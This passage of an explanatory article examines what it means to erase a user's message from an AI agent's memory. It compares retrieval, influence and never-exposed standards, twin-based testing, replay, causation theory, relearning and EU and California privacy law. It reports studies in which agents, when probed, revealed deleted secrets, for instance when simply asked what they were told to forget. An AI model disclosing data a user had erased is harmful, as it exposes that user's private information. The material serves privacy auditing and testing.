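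Saleh and colleagues then removed the closure by deleting every summary that listed the deleted message among its sources and rebuilding each one from the remaining messages. After this, no model revealed any part of a code.

This requires a complete list of sources, which the benchmark supplied. A memory layer in actual use has to keep its own list for text that a model writes freely, and there is a lot of it. In one of Ameur and colleagues' runs, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

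Testing can also put the deleted code back into the agent's memory. Saleh and colleagues looked at 76 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had revealed the code. In a new session, the model revealed it again in 64 of those cases when its earlier answer had not been saved to memory, and in all 76 when it had. The other two models showed no consistent effect. Testers can avoid the problem by questioning a copy of the agent.

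### What zero recoveries can establish

Suppose an agent reveals a deleted record with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no recoveries at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a run of 200 zeros still allows at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

When more than 30 trials produce no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing the harms of medical treatments. A provider that found no recoverable records in 200 deletion tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 deletions would leave about 150 records recoverable, so 200 clean tests are weak evidence that a large service erases records reliably.

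The trials also have to be independent. Saleh and colleagues questioned the agent in eight ways about the same 200 cases, which does not make 1,600 independent trials. Yao and colleagues asked six questions about each of 30 sessions, which counts as 30 trials per benchmark, not 180. With zero recoveries in 30 trials, the true recovery rate could still be almost 10%.

Even with enough independent trials, the limit applies only to the kinds of records and questions tested, and only if the scoring works. The medical guide therefore also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. In one of Saleh and colleagues' comparisons, two models officially scored zero even though the complete code appeared in 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's.

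Zero recovery can be the wrong target for an ordinary fact, because a never-exposed twin might infer the fact from other messages, though it is the right target for a random code, which the twin could not guess. The simplest memory system that Zhang and colleagues tested stores only the messages, word for word. Once the software deletes the messages that state a secret, the store matches a never-exposed twin's, because the researchers wrote the conversations in advance and no later message would have changed. The erasure therefore fully meets the never-exposed standard, even though a model that read the relevant remaining messages still worked out 96–99% of the secrets.

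A tester therefore has to compare two rates, the erased agent's and the twin's. A small test can miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference does not show that the rates match. Yao and colleagues make this point about their own tests with random word choice and leave formal tests of equivalence to later work. An equivalence test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

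### Which twin to compare with

The proof that replay works assumes that the agent either makes no random choices or repeats the same ones, that every later input is what the twin would have received, and that the agent has taken no lasting action in the outside world since the record arrived. An operator can handle each assumption in more than one way, and the method used changes what the comparison measures.

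| How the tester builds the twin | What the comparison measures | What happens in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the record and keep every later input | What the agent itself made of the record | The landlord's email stays as it was |
| Remove the record and let other people respond differently | Everything that followed from the record, including through other people | Someone has to guess what the landlord would have written |
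| Replace the record with a neutral one and keep every later input | The effect of what the record said, but not of its arrival | A log line saying that a message arrived makes no difference |
| Remove the record and keep everything the agent later wrote | Only the record's direct effect | The summary and the profile note stay |
| Re-run with the original random choices | One particular alternative history | The assistant gives one definite piece of advice on day 20 |
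| Re-run many times with new random choices | How likely each alternative history is | The assistant recommends each lease in some share of the runs |

Yao and colleagues' twin uses the first construction, and Saleh and colleagues' twin uses the third. Dana got the fourth by deleting only the day-12 message. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses a construction similar to the fourth to measure a step's direct effect, but cautions that without that step the agent might rarely have produced the later actions that the tester keeps. Dana's assistant, for example, would very likely not have summarised a plan that nobody had mentioned.

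### Messages that answer advice the agent never gave

Keeping later inputs is reasonable for a weather report or an old document, which would have been the same anyway, but less reasonable for a conversation. Suppose the replayed assistant recommends a twelve-month lease on day 20, and the next message in the log is from Dana: "Thanks, I signed the six-month lease you suggested." The assistant must then continue a conversation that makes no sense. It also learns something about her plans that it might not otherwise have learned. Yao and colleagues list such human replies among the cases their guarantee does not cover.

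Cohen and colleagues make the same choice in deletion-as-control, stating explicitly that the environment's messages do not have to be plausible in a world without Alice. On this view, the twin's history does not have to be one that could have happened, because it is used only to separate what the system did with the data from what other people did.

An operator who wants a believable history has to change the later messages. Garg and colleagues let everyone else act differently in the run without the user, but only if the user has passed nothing on to others. One of their examples shows why they need this condition. A service computes a user's pseudonym from her real name. She opens a second account with the pseudonym as her name, then deletes the first. The second account still contains information derived from her real name, but the service cannot detect that she transferred it.

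A language model could write the email that the landlord might have sent, but putting invented emails into Dana's memory would be worse than leaving the real one. It is more defensible to ask Dana whether she also wants to erase her thank-you message and the landlord's email. That makes the request larger, but she can see what she is giving up.

### One alternative history or many

Random word choice gives the twin many possible states. To reproduce a particular one, the software can save the random numbers from the original run and reuse them. When Yao and colleagues gave the replay and the full reset the same random numbers, the two produced the same text, token for token, in all 450 comparisons.

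Replay is harder on a commercial service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same request to a model server can return different results, even though the model's own computation is deterministic. According to Mahale, the operator must control the random numbers and also ensure that the result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. The operator also needs the original model. If the provider switched Dana to a new model on day 20, the replay must use the old one for days 12 to 19. A restored agent may also decide differently because it reads a different time, as with the agent described in *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which relies on the "current" time without recording it.

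Which twin results also depends on how the software uses random numbers to choose words. Suppose the assistant would recommend a six-month lease with probability 60% and a twelve-month lease with probability 40%, and that without Dana's message these probabilities swap. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the options from most to least likely, so a number below 0.6 selects the more likely lease and a higher number selects the other. A draw of 0.7 therefore gives the twelve-month lease in the original run and the six-month lease in the twin's run. Removing Dana's message, which was a reason for a short lease, has changed the advice from a long lease to a short one.

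*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sampling method that adds a separate random number to each possible word's score and picks the word with the highest total. If a rerun uses the same random numbers, a word picked in the original run is picked again unless some other word has become more likely relative to it. If nobody saved the numbers, the operator can use a technique from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to draw numbers that would have produced the text the model wrote.

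Exact unlearning requires only a state drawn from the twin's distribution, not a particular twin, so an operator who only wants to erase a record can run a single replay with new random numbers. The operator must accept whatever state comes out, because running twenty replays and keeping the one most like Dana's old assistant would make the choice depend on the old state, and so on the deleted message.

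An auditor who wants to know what the message changed needs many runs with it and many without it. Mahale shows why fewer runs can mislead, using an invented chain of four steps. One step fetches information that decides the result, and an earlier step has no connection to the result. When Mahale changed either step, regenerated everything after it and compared the average result with the original run, the two steps appeared to have exactly the same effect, because changing the unconnected step also regenerated the decisive one.

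Reusing the original random numbers corrected this, and the unconnected step scored zero. But the decisive step also scored zero in about one run in ten. That step affects the result both directly and through a later step, and in those runs the two effects cancelled exactly. If an auditor replays Dana's month once with the original random numbers and gets the same advice, the message may still have influenced the assistant.

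### Actions already taken

Suppose Dana's assistant also paid the deposit on the six-month lease. Restoring its state from day 11 does not bring the money back. During a replay, Yao and colleagues' software simulates actions like this one instead of carrying them out, and uses identification numbers to avoid repeating a call. But when the agent resumes normal work, it may try to pay the deposit again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents make tool calls that differ from the originals and so get past ordinary checks for duplicates.

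*Safe to Resume?* recommends keeping durable records of an agent's effects on the outside world. In Dana's case, the assistant would see from such a record that it had paid a deposit on a six-month lease. It would then be less likely to pay twice, but it would no longer match a twin that had recommended twelve months and made no payment. The operator has to decide which past actions the agent needs to know about and list them as exceptions to the erasure.

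## Cases that meet one standard and fail another

If retrieval is ranked as the weakest standard and never-exposed as the strongest, half of the cases in this table meet a stronger standard but fail a weaker one. The three standards therefore can't be treated as three strengths of one requirement.

The retrieval verdicts concern someone who can read all storage, backups included. The other verdicts concern the running agent and everything it can read.

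| Case | Retrieval | Influence | Never-exposed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover note: the provider destroys every copy of the day-12 message and the summary, but the profile note stays | Met | Failed | Failed | The note does not reveal the message but still changes the assistant's advice |
| Sealed backup: the provider replays the month without the message, but the day-29 backup still contains it | Failed | Met | Met | The agent cannot read the backup, and its own state matches the twin's |
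| Correct guess: the provider replays the month and destroys the backups, and the assistant infers the plan from days 5 and 8 | Met for the message, failed for the fact | Met | Met | The twin makes the same guess |
| Deletion marker: nothing from the message remains, but the numbering jumps from 411 to 413 | Met | Met | Failed | The gap is the same whatever the message said, but the twin has no gap |
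| Repeated message: Dana states her plan again on day 13, and the summary from day 12 stays | Failed | Depends on what "cause" means | Met, if the summary has no date | The twin would have written the same summary a day later |
| Faster relearning: every answer matches the twin's, but the assistant would save the plan sooner if Dana mentioned it again | Met | Failed | Failed, though questions alone will not reveal it | A leftover counter affects what the assistant does later |

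If a server fails and the provider restores the sealed day-29 backup, the assistant will read the message again. The influence standard covers later states, so to meet it, the provider must either never restore that backup or repeat the deletion after every restore.

### Guesses the twin would also make

A correct guess can make two of the standards impossible to meet together. Suppose someone asks the never-exposed twin whether Dana is about to leave her job, and it answers "probably" in 40% of runs. An erased assistant that does the same matches its twin but reveals Dana's plan. If the provider instructs the assistant never to guess, it is less likely to reveal the plan but no longer matches the twin. Yao and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover facts that correlate with the target.

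Benchmarks differ in how they treat such guesses. Saleh and colleagues count every correct reconstruction as a disclosure, even if the control agent, which never saw the data, produces it too. They report the difference between the two agents separately. Lin and colleagues also measure leakage directly, and use the gap between the tested agent and one that holds only the retained data as one of their measures of usefulness.

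Some of the requests that Xie and colleagues tested concern a conclusion that nobody stated. No single message contains it, so there is no obvious message to leave out when constructing a twin. Their test checks only whether the conclusion is gone, not whether the facts behind it survive. A system can therefore pass by losing some of those facts or by refusing to draw the inference.

### Traces of the deletion itself

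A gap between messages 411 and 413 shows that someone removed a message and roughly when it arrived, but not what it said. Other markers do reveal content. If a system stores every message, it also stores the request to forget, so "please forget that I'm quitting in March" becomes a new copy of the plan. After Yao and colleagues told agents to forget something, the question "what were you told to forget?" alone got the agents to reveal it in 87% to 100% of sessions.

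Saleh and colleagues tested a write filter that leaves a less obvious marker. When a user deletes a value, the software uses a secret key to compute a fingerprint of it and stores the fingerprint where someone questioning the agent cannot reach it. The software then blocks any attempt to save a value with the same fingerprint, so an agent that has reconstructed a deleted code cannot write it back into memory.

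But the filter fails the influence standard. If the deleted code was 7341, the agent can save 7342 but never 7341, so the deleted content still affects what it stores. Anyone who obtains both the key and the fingerprint can also test all 10,000 possible four-digit codes.

A search index might keep traces too. Wang and colleagues deleted 100 medical items from an agent's memory and tested whether they could detect that an item had ever been there. A score of 0.5 on this test is no better than guessing. The score was 0.547 before they rebuilt the index and 0.518 afterwards, compared with 0.502 for a retrained system. With 100 deleted items, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.518 and 0.502, so this is weak evidence that a rebuilt index keeps a trace.

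### A summary with two possible sources

Suppose Dana states her plan on day 12 and the assistant adds it to a running summary that night. She repeats the plan on day 13, but the assistant doesn't change the summary because it only changes a line when a new message contradicts it. If Dana then deletes the day-12 message, it is unclear whether the line still shows that message's influence. The message led to the line, but without it the assistant would have written the same line one night later.

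Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, says that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He does not require this dependence for causation, because in cases of *pre-emption* one event causes an effect that a backup would otherwise have caused. He counts an event as a cause if a chain of events leads from it to the effect, with each event depending on the one before.

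Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy, who was about to throw, sees this and puts his rock down. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. But once Billy has put his rock down, the breaking depends on the flight of Suzy's rock, and the flight depends on her throw. Tracing this chain of dependence therefore correctly identifies her throw as a cause.

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) discusses a case with no such chain. Billy also throws a rock at the bottle, but Suzy's arrives first. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so the breaking doesn't depend on any part of that flight. Yet Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle. Dana's summary has the same structure, because if the assistant hadn't written the line on day 12, it would have written it on day 13.

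Hall concludes that "cause" has two meanings. An effect *depends* on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. A cause *produces* an effect if it helps bring the effect about, typically through a connected series of events. The day-12 message produced the line in the summary, but the line does not depend on the message.

Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bombing mission, and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although the fight happened hundreds of miles away and had no physical effect on Suzy. Similarly, suppose the day-12 message led Dana's assistant to cancel a cleanup of old housing notes. A note from day 3 still exists only because of the message, but the message contributed nothing to its text.

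Most of the formal definitions test whether the result depends on the data. The influence standard, the never-exposed standard, certified removal and deletion-as-control all compare the result with a run in which the data was different or absent. Under all four, Dana's summary can stay but the day-3 note must be deleted.

The closure is based on production, so it contains everything the message might have helped to produce. That includes the summary but not the day-3 note, so deleting the closure removes the summary and keeps the note, the opposite choice in both cases. The retrieval standard uses neither notion, because it concerns what someone can recover now, and the summary states the plan regardless of which message produced it.

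Replaying the month without the day-12 message resolves both cases. During the replay, the assistant writes the summary from the day-13 message, and the cleanup removes the old note. But the software must remove the plan only where it first arrived, as in Yao and colleagues' definition. If it also removes the plan from the day-13 message, the result will lack a summary that the twin has.

An operator needs a rule that works for every user, and leaving summaries unchanged gives the right result for Dana only because she repeated herself. The influence standard rules out this policy because the standard's condition must hold for every possible set of other inputs. Certified removal must also hold for every dataset, so it is not refuted by the objection from Thudi and colleagues that different data can produce the same weights.

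If the assistant had read both messages together and then written one line, each message would have an equal claim to be the cause. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. Lewis sets it aside because he has no firm opinions about such cases, but an operator has to decide them. Suppose Dana deletes both messages, and the operator checks each request separately against the original history. Removing either message alone would not have changed the line, because the other was enough to produce it, so the line survives both deletions. To avoid this, the operator must leave out both messages when checking the second request.

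### Learning the same thing again

Some traces have no visible effect until the agent learns the same thing again. Ebbinghaus (1885), in *Memory*, explained how to detect such traces in people. Someone learns a poem by heart and half a year later cannot recall it. Learning it again still takes fewer repetitions than the first time, so something of the poem must have survived. Psychologists call this difference *savings* and often express it as a share of the original effort:

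$$\text{savings} = \frac{n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{again}}}{n_{\text{first}}}.$$

If the poem took 20 repetitions at first and 12 the second time, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus also compared relearning with learning a similar new poem. Suppose the new poem now takes 16 repetitions. The person has evidently become better at learning poems in general, and the advantage specific to the old poem is only 4 repetitions out of 16, or 25%. For an erasure, the twin provides the comparison:

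$$\text{savings} = \frac{n_{\text{twin}} - n_{\text{erased}}}{n_{\text{twin}}}.$$

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares two language models. One learned from text that included the material to be forgotten, while the other was never trained on that material and learned from ordinary web text in its place. The experimenters trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs agreed almost perfectly, even on the material to be forgotten. When both models then trained on that material, the first still learned it significantly faster.

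*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a similar effect in speech models. The models learned one language and then switched entirely to another, like children adopted from abroad. When trained on the first language again, they reached a set accuracy in fewer steps than models that had never learned it.

Forgotten answers can return even when the new training text does not contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored the answers, even though it was about different people or things. Text about the same people or things in a different format did not. Such recovery is stronger evidence of a trace than recovery after training on the answers themselves, because a model that had never seen the answers could not learn them from text that lacks them.

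Many relearning tests train the model on the same data it was meant to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one removal method to lower a model's accuracy on the target data from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. One round of training on that data raised it to about 77%. But they measured recovery against the original model, and a model that had never seen the data would probably also have improved after training on it.

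Relearning sometimes recovers little. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts about five topics from a model and then trained it on two of them. After 1,000 training steps, the model correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. Without the score of a model never exposed to those facts, we cannot tell whether even those nine answers show a trace of them.

Accuracy on the target questions can also recover because further training repairs general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model so damaged by removal that its general accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing. Further training raised its accuracy on the target questions by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%, so it had mainly repaired the model. Testers can detect this by also measuring how fast the model learns unrelated facts, as Ebbinghaus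 used a new poem as a comparison.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that further training creates a new model and so does not probe the erased one. This is a good objection if the standard is what someone can retrieve by asking the model questions. It is weaker for the never-exposed standard, because the tester can give the twin the same training. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models after that training must come from a difference that existed before it.

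An agent's weights stay fixed during use, so any savings would come from its memory software. Suppose Dana's assistant adds a subject to her profile after three searches about it, and the day-12 message led to two searches about her job. The provider removes everything the assistant wrote because of the message but overlooks the search counter. If Dana mentions her plan again on day 40, the assistant will save it after one search, while the twin will need three. The savings are 67%, even though the assistant and the twin gave the same answers before day 40.

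An agent can also relearn too slowly. Saleh and colleagues' filter blocks the deleted code even if the user later wants the agent to save it again. Xie and colleagues' relearning test would not detect such a filter, because the test uses a new value instead of the deleted one.

### What a complete match guarantees

Some implications between the standards do hold. Let *x* be the deleted message, *u* everything else that reached the agent, and *W*(*x*, *u*) everything a checker can read after the erasure, including backups. Let *W*₀(*u*) be what the checker could read if the message had never arrived. A complete match means that

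$$W(x,u) \overset{d}{=} W_0(u) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } u.$$

The right-hand side does not contain *x*, so the erasure also meets the influence standard. The match also covers relearning, because an agent's future behavior depends only on its state, its later inputs and chance.

A complete match also limits what a checker can learn about the message. By Bayes' rule, someone who knows *u* and then reads the files *w* should believe that the message was *x* with probability

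$$P(x \mid w,u) = \frac{P(w \mid x,u)\,P(x \mid u)}{\sum_{x'} P(w \mid x',u)\,P(x' \mid u)} = P(x \mid u).$$

The term *P*(*w* | *x*, *u*) is the same for every *x*, so it cancels. If Dana's other messages make a reader 40% sure that she announced her plan on day 12, the reader is still 40% sure after reading every file. But if those messages already reveal the plan, an exact match does not hide it. With certified removal at ε = 0.1 instead of an exact match, the reader's confidence could rise to at most 45%.

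This argument needs only the influence standard, as long as that standard covers everything the checker can read. The never-exposed standard also requires that the message's arrival leave no trace. If the influence standard holds, an operator can test for this by sending an agent a harmless message, erasing it, and comparing the agent with one that never received it. If the two match, they would match for any other message, because the content of an erased message makes no difference.

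Files that fail the influence standard can reveal something about the message even if nobody can recover it. Suppose the note about short commitments appears in 30% of runs in which Dana announces her plan and in 20% of runs in which she says something else. If our reader was 40% sure that Dana announced her plan, reading the note makes them 50% sure, which is far too little information to recover the message.

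The guarantee has four conditions:

- *W* must include everything the checker can read, so a sealed backup counts if the checker can open it. Encrypted copies count even when the key is gone. They do depend on the message, so for them a match can only mean that no feasible test distinguishes the two cases.
- The twin must receive the same other inputs, including the landlord's email, and the checker can still learn from those.
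- The match must hold for every message the user might have sent. If erasure left no trace of messages about work but left a mark for messages about health, a store without a mark would reveal that the deleted message was not about health.
- The checker must have no earlier copy and remember no earlier answers, because comparing old with new can reveal what is missing. Even knowing that Dana requested a deletion is informative, because people do not choose at random what to delete.

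## Which standard privacy law requires

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to have their personal data erased, but it does not define erasure. If Dana lived in the EU and asked her assistant's provider to erase the day-12 message, the provider would have to decide whether the right applies, which of the things it stores count as data about Dana, and what to do with each.

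### When a company has to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR binds the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body made up of the EU's privacy regulators, reviewed how companies apply the article in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A controller must erase data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

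- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing is always enough.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to erase the data.
- The company collected the data from a child, on the basis of consent, through an online service.

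A company may refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archives, research or statistics, or for legal claims.

Dana's ground for erasure depends on why the provider was allowed to use her message. If the provider relied on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it relied on its contract with her, she can argue that the provider no longer needs the message to provide the assistant.

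Suppose the provider also handled the deposit on Dana's flat, and accounting law requires it to keep the payment record. The exception to erasure covers only what that obligation makes necessary. It allows the provider to keep the record for its accounts, but not to let the assistant read it when advising Dana. The record can then fail the retrieval standard while meeting the influence standard. The EDPB found that companies that lawfully refuse an erasure request do not always separate the data or restrict its use in this way.

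None of this applies if Dana runs an open-source agent on her own computer for her own affairs, because the GDPR excludes purely personal and household activity.

Under Article 19, a company that erases data must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the company made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other companies that use copies. Britain kept both articles in its *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

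Suppose the assistant sent Dana's plan to a letting agency while looking for flats. The provider must notify the agency, which must then decide whether to erase its own copy. But the landlord learned of the move from Dana, so the provider has nobody to notify about the landlord's email. The duty covers the provider's own disclosures, not everything that followed from the data. Deletion-as-control, described earlier, sets a similar limit.

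A company can also notify too many people. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) describes a €7 million fine that Sweden's regulator imposed on Google. Google told websites when it removed links to their pages from its search results, and the regulator found no legal basis for these notifications.

### Identifying the person

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not regulate anonymous information, so a company might comply with Dana's request by destroying the data or making sure nobody can connect it to her.

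Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the articles, contains the test. A company has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, explain how to apply it:

1. Decide who might hold or obtain the information.
2. Ask whether the information relates to a person at all.
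3. For each party, estimate how likely it is to identify that person. The estimate depends on the data, any other information the party could get, the time and cost involved, and present and foreseeable technology.

The information is anonymous for a party if the likelihood is insignificant. It does not have to be zero.

This is a retrieval standard because the result depends on who is trying to retrieve the memory and what means they have. The EDPB's list of parties includes rogue employees, friends, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, so a company may have to consider a thief who reads all of its storage.

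It cannot always dismiss that thief just because theft is illegal. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company wants to share data with a public authority. Only the media company holds the extra information needed to identify anyone, but its network security is getting out of date, and hackers have broken into its systems before. The data are anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for hackers, who could intercept them and then take the extra information from the company's servers.

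The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would want to identify people. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, so it can only supplement technical protection.

Destroying an encryption key can pass this test. If the day-29 backup holds an encrypted copy of Dana's message and the provider has wiped the key, the message is anonymous as long as nobody is reasonably likely to recover the key or break the cipher. But according to the EDPB, data become personal again if better technology makes identification realistic, and the company is then accountable for what it does with them.

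Unlike the retrieval standard, Recital 26 concerns whether information can be connected with a person. If the provider copies Dana's sentence "I will quit in March" into a file of a million unsigned sentences, anyone with the file can read it, so it is still retrievable. But if nobody can connect it with Dana, it is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. This exception rarely covers an assistant's memory, because the provider keeps it under the user's account so that the assistant can use it for that user.

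### Changes to the definition in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this into the GDPR. Under the proposed text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published, information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. But under the EDPB's guidelines, it does become personal for a company that is reasonably likely to pass it to such a recipient.

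The EU's national governments agreed on their own position in October 2026, and the Council announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the definition has not changed yet.

The outcome matters little for Dana's own provider, which knows whose memory it holds. Privacy law also covers a firm that only stores the memory on the provider's behalf, because the EDPB judges that firm by what the provider can identify. An independent research institute might benefit if it received transcripts without names and had no realistic way to find out who wrote them.

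### Whether derived memories have to go

Garg and colleagues, who proposed deletion-as-confidentiality, read the GDPR as covering only the data themselves, not the results of processing them. The wording gives this reading some support. Article 17 refers to erasing personal data and does not mention their effects. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the assistant did nothing wrong when it wrote a summary on day 12.

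But the results of processing can be personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his marked script. The Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Information, including opinions, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The court added that a candidate may ask for the answers and comments to be erased after a time, which it said meant destroying them.

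The examiner's comments resemble a derived memory, since someone read what Nowak had written and recorded an opinion about him. The note "prefers short commitments" is likewise an opinion about Dana, based on something she wrote. The same court had set a limit earlier, in *YS* (2014), where it held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. By the same reasoning, a general explanation of tenancy law in the assistant's lease recommendation might not be personal data, but the profile note is, because it describes Dana.

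Applying the court's test to other things that might remain after day 30 gives these results:

| What remains | Personal data about Dana? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The night-time summary | Yes | It states her plan |
| The note "prefers short commitments" | Yes | It describes her, and the assistant treats her differently because of it |
| A counter of searches about her job | Probably | It belongs to her account and affects what the assistant saves about her |
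| The landlord's email | Yes | It concerns her move, though it may also be personal data about the landlord |
| A tip shared by all users' assistants: "offer short leases to people who ask about notice periods" | No, if nobody can trace it to her | It describes users in general |

In the last row, the GDPR requires less than the influence standard does. The day-12 message may have led to the tip and may change the advice that thousands of people get, but the provider can keep it.

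Even where the answer is yes, the provider has to erase an item only if a ground for erasure applies to it, and the provider may argue that it still needs the profile note to give useful advice. Dana can respond by withdrawing consent to the whole profile, or by objecting if the provider relies on its own interests. She must first know that the note exists, which she can find out by using her separate right under the GDPR to a copy of her data.

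The law gives Dana rights over each item about her, however it was produced. It does not expressly require a company to erase an item just because it came from another item the company has erased. A record of the closure still helps the provider find the data it needs to check. The EDPB found that some companies could not locate all the data a request covered, and one assumed that requests never covered emails.

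California's Consumer Privacy Act treats derived memories differently. It defines personal information to include inferences about a consumer's preferences that a business draws to create a profile, and Dana's note fits that description closely. But its right to delete covers information the business collected *from* the consumer. Dana never told the assistant that she prefers short commitments, so a business could argue that it may keep the note. The state's newer rules for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, do extend deletion to inferences.

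### Guesses from the data that remain

The assistant might still guess Dana's plan from her messages of days 5 and 8. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an inference that a system has stored from one it could draw. A stored inference is a new item of data, so protecting the person may require deleting it. If the system could draw the inference but hasn't stored it, the paper suggests that stopping the system from stating it may be more appropriate. The paper adds that the ability to infer something may not matter if the complaint was lack of consent and the remaining data were collected with consent.

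On that view, Dana's assistant may keep the two early messages, and its guess causes no difficulty until it writes "probably leaving her job" in her profile. That line is personal data, and she can ask the provider to erase it. She may have to ask repeatedly, since nothing prevents the assistant from making the same guess the next week.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that privacy law should focus more on influence, because the law is meant to give people control over how others represent and remember them, and people lose that control if their data keep shaping what a model produces. This is a good argument for the influence standard, but it is based on the law's purpose, not its wording.

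Hutson and colleagues also apply this argument to models that are statistically indistinguishable from ones that never had the data, but it is weaker there. A model that never had a person's data would reveal the same things about that person just as often, so the deleted data are not the cause. They could point to one exception, an attacker who compares the model with its earlier version.

### Backups

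For its review, the EDPB collected answers from 764 organisations through 32 regulators. Half of the regulators raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. Some excluded backups from erasure without giving a reason.

The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, since backups are meant to preserve data intact. In that case, the company should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. But the EDPB has not yet explained what "without undue delay" means for backups.

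Restoring and cleaning a backup can be practical. Sun and colleagues tested this on Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine whose delete command only marks an item as deleted at first. They loaded 36 million posts and wrote a script that removes selected items from the index, caches, logs and snapshots. Elasticsearch cannot delete one item from a snapshot, so the script restored the snapshot on another server, deleted the item there and saved a new snapshot. This took about 24 minutes. Clearing the caches slowed searches to 50–60% of their normal speed for a few seconds. The test used a single 33-gigabyte collection, so it is weak evidence about how the method would work for a company with thousands of large backups.

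The UK regulator's guidance lets a company leave data in a backup until the next scheduled overwrite if the company puts the data "beyond use". The regulator's older guidance on deletion, from 2014, lists four conditions for this. The company must not use the data to make decisions about the person or in any other way that affects that person. It must also deny other organisations access to the data, keep the data secure, and commit to deleting the data permanently when that becomes possible.

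The first condition is close to the influence standard. A sealed backup of Dana's message would satisfy this condition as long as the provider did not restore the backup.

California similarly lets a business delay deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. Both rules therefore allow a copy that fails the retrieval standard, as long as it stays out of use.

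### Anonymising data instead of deleting them

Many companies in the EDPB's review answered erasure requests by anonymising the data, often to keep it for statistics. Some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which is not enough to count as anonymisation.

Regulators have sometimes accepted proper anonymisation as erasure. In December 2018, Austria's regulator considered an insurer that had removed the link between its records and a former customer. It held that the insurer could choose this method, provided that neither the insurer nor anyone else could restore the link without disproportionate effort. The possibility of a future technique restoring it did not make the erasure inadequate.

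Other decisions have gone against companies that relied on anonymisation. Sun and colleagues report that Denmark's regulator acted against a taxi company in 2019 because its supposedly anonymous records of nine million rides still contained enough information to reconstruct the originals. In 2020, Greece's regulator reprimanded the insurer Axa for anonymising customer data to keep it past its expiry date or after an erasure request. Anonymising is itself a use of personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for it.

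The Danish case concerned poor anonymisation, but the Greek one suggests that even good anonymisation may not always replace deletion. The EDPB's draft guidelines expressly give no guidance on laws that require a company to erase the original data, so they do not settle the matter.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

A provider can also suppress Dana's data, which means keeping them but stopping the assistant from mentioning them. Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression serve different legal purposes, so neither can replace the other.

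If a company trained a model on someone's data without permission, the wrong is the use of the data, and blocking certain answers does not remedy it. If the harm comes from what other people can see, removing the data may not be enough, because a model retrained without it can still produce the same information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may generate from what it has learned about other numbers.

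Suppression and removal can also conflict. A filter that blocks a phone number needs some record of the number to recognise it, so suppression may require a company to keep information that removal would destroy.

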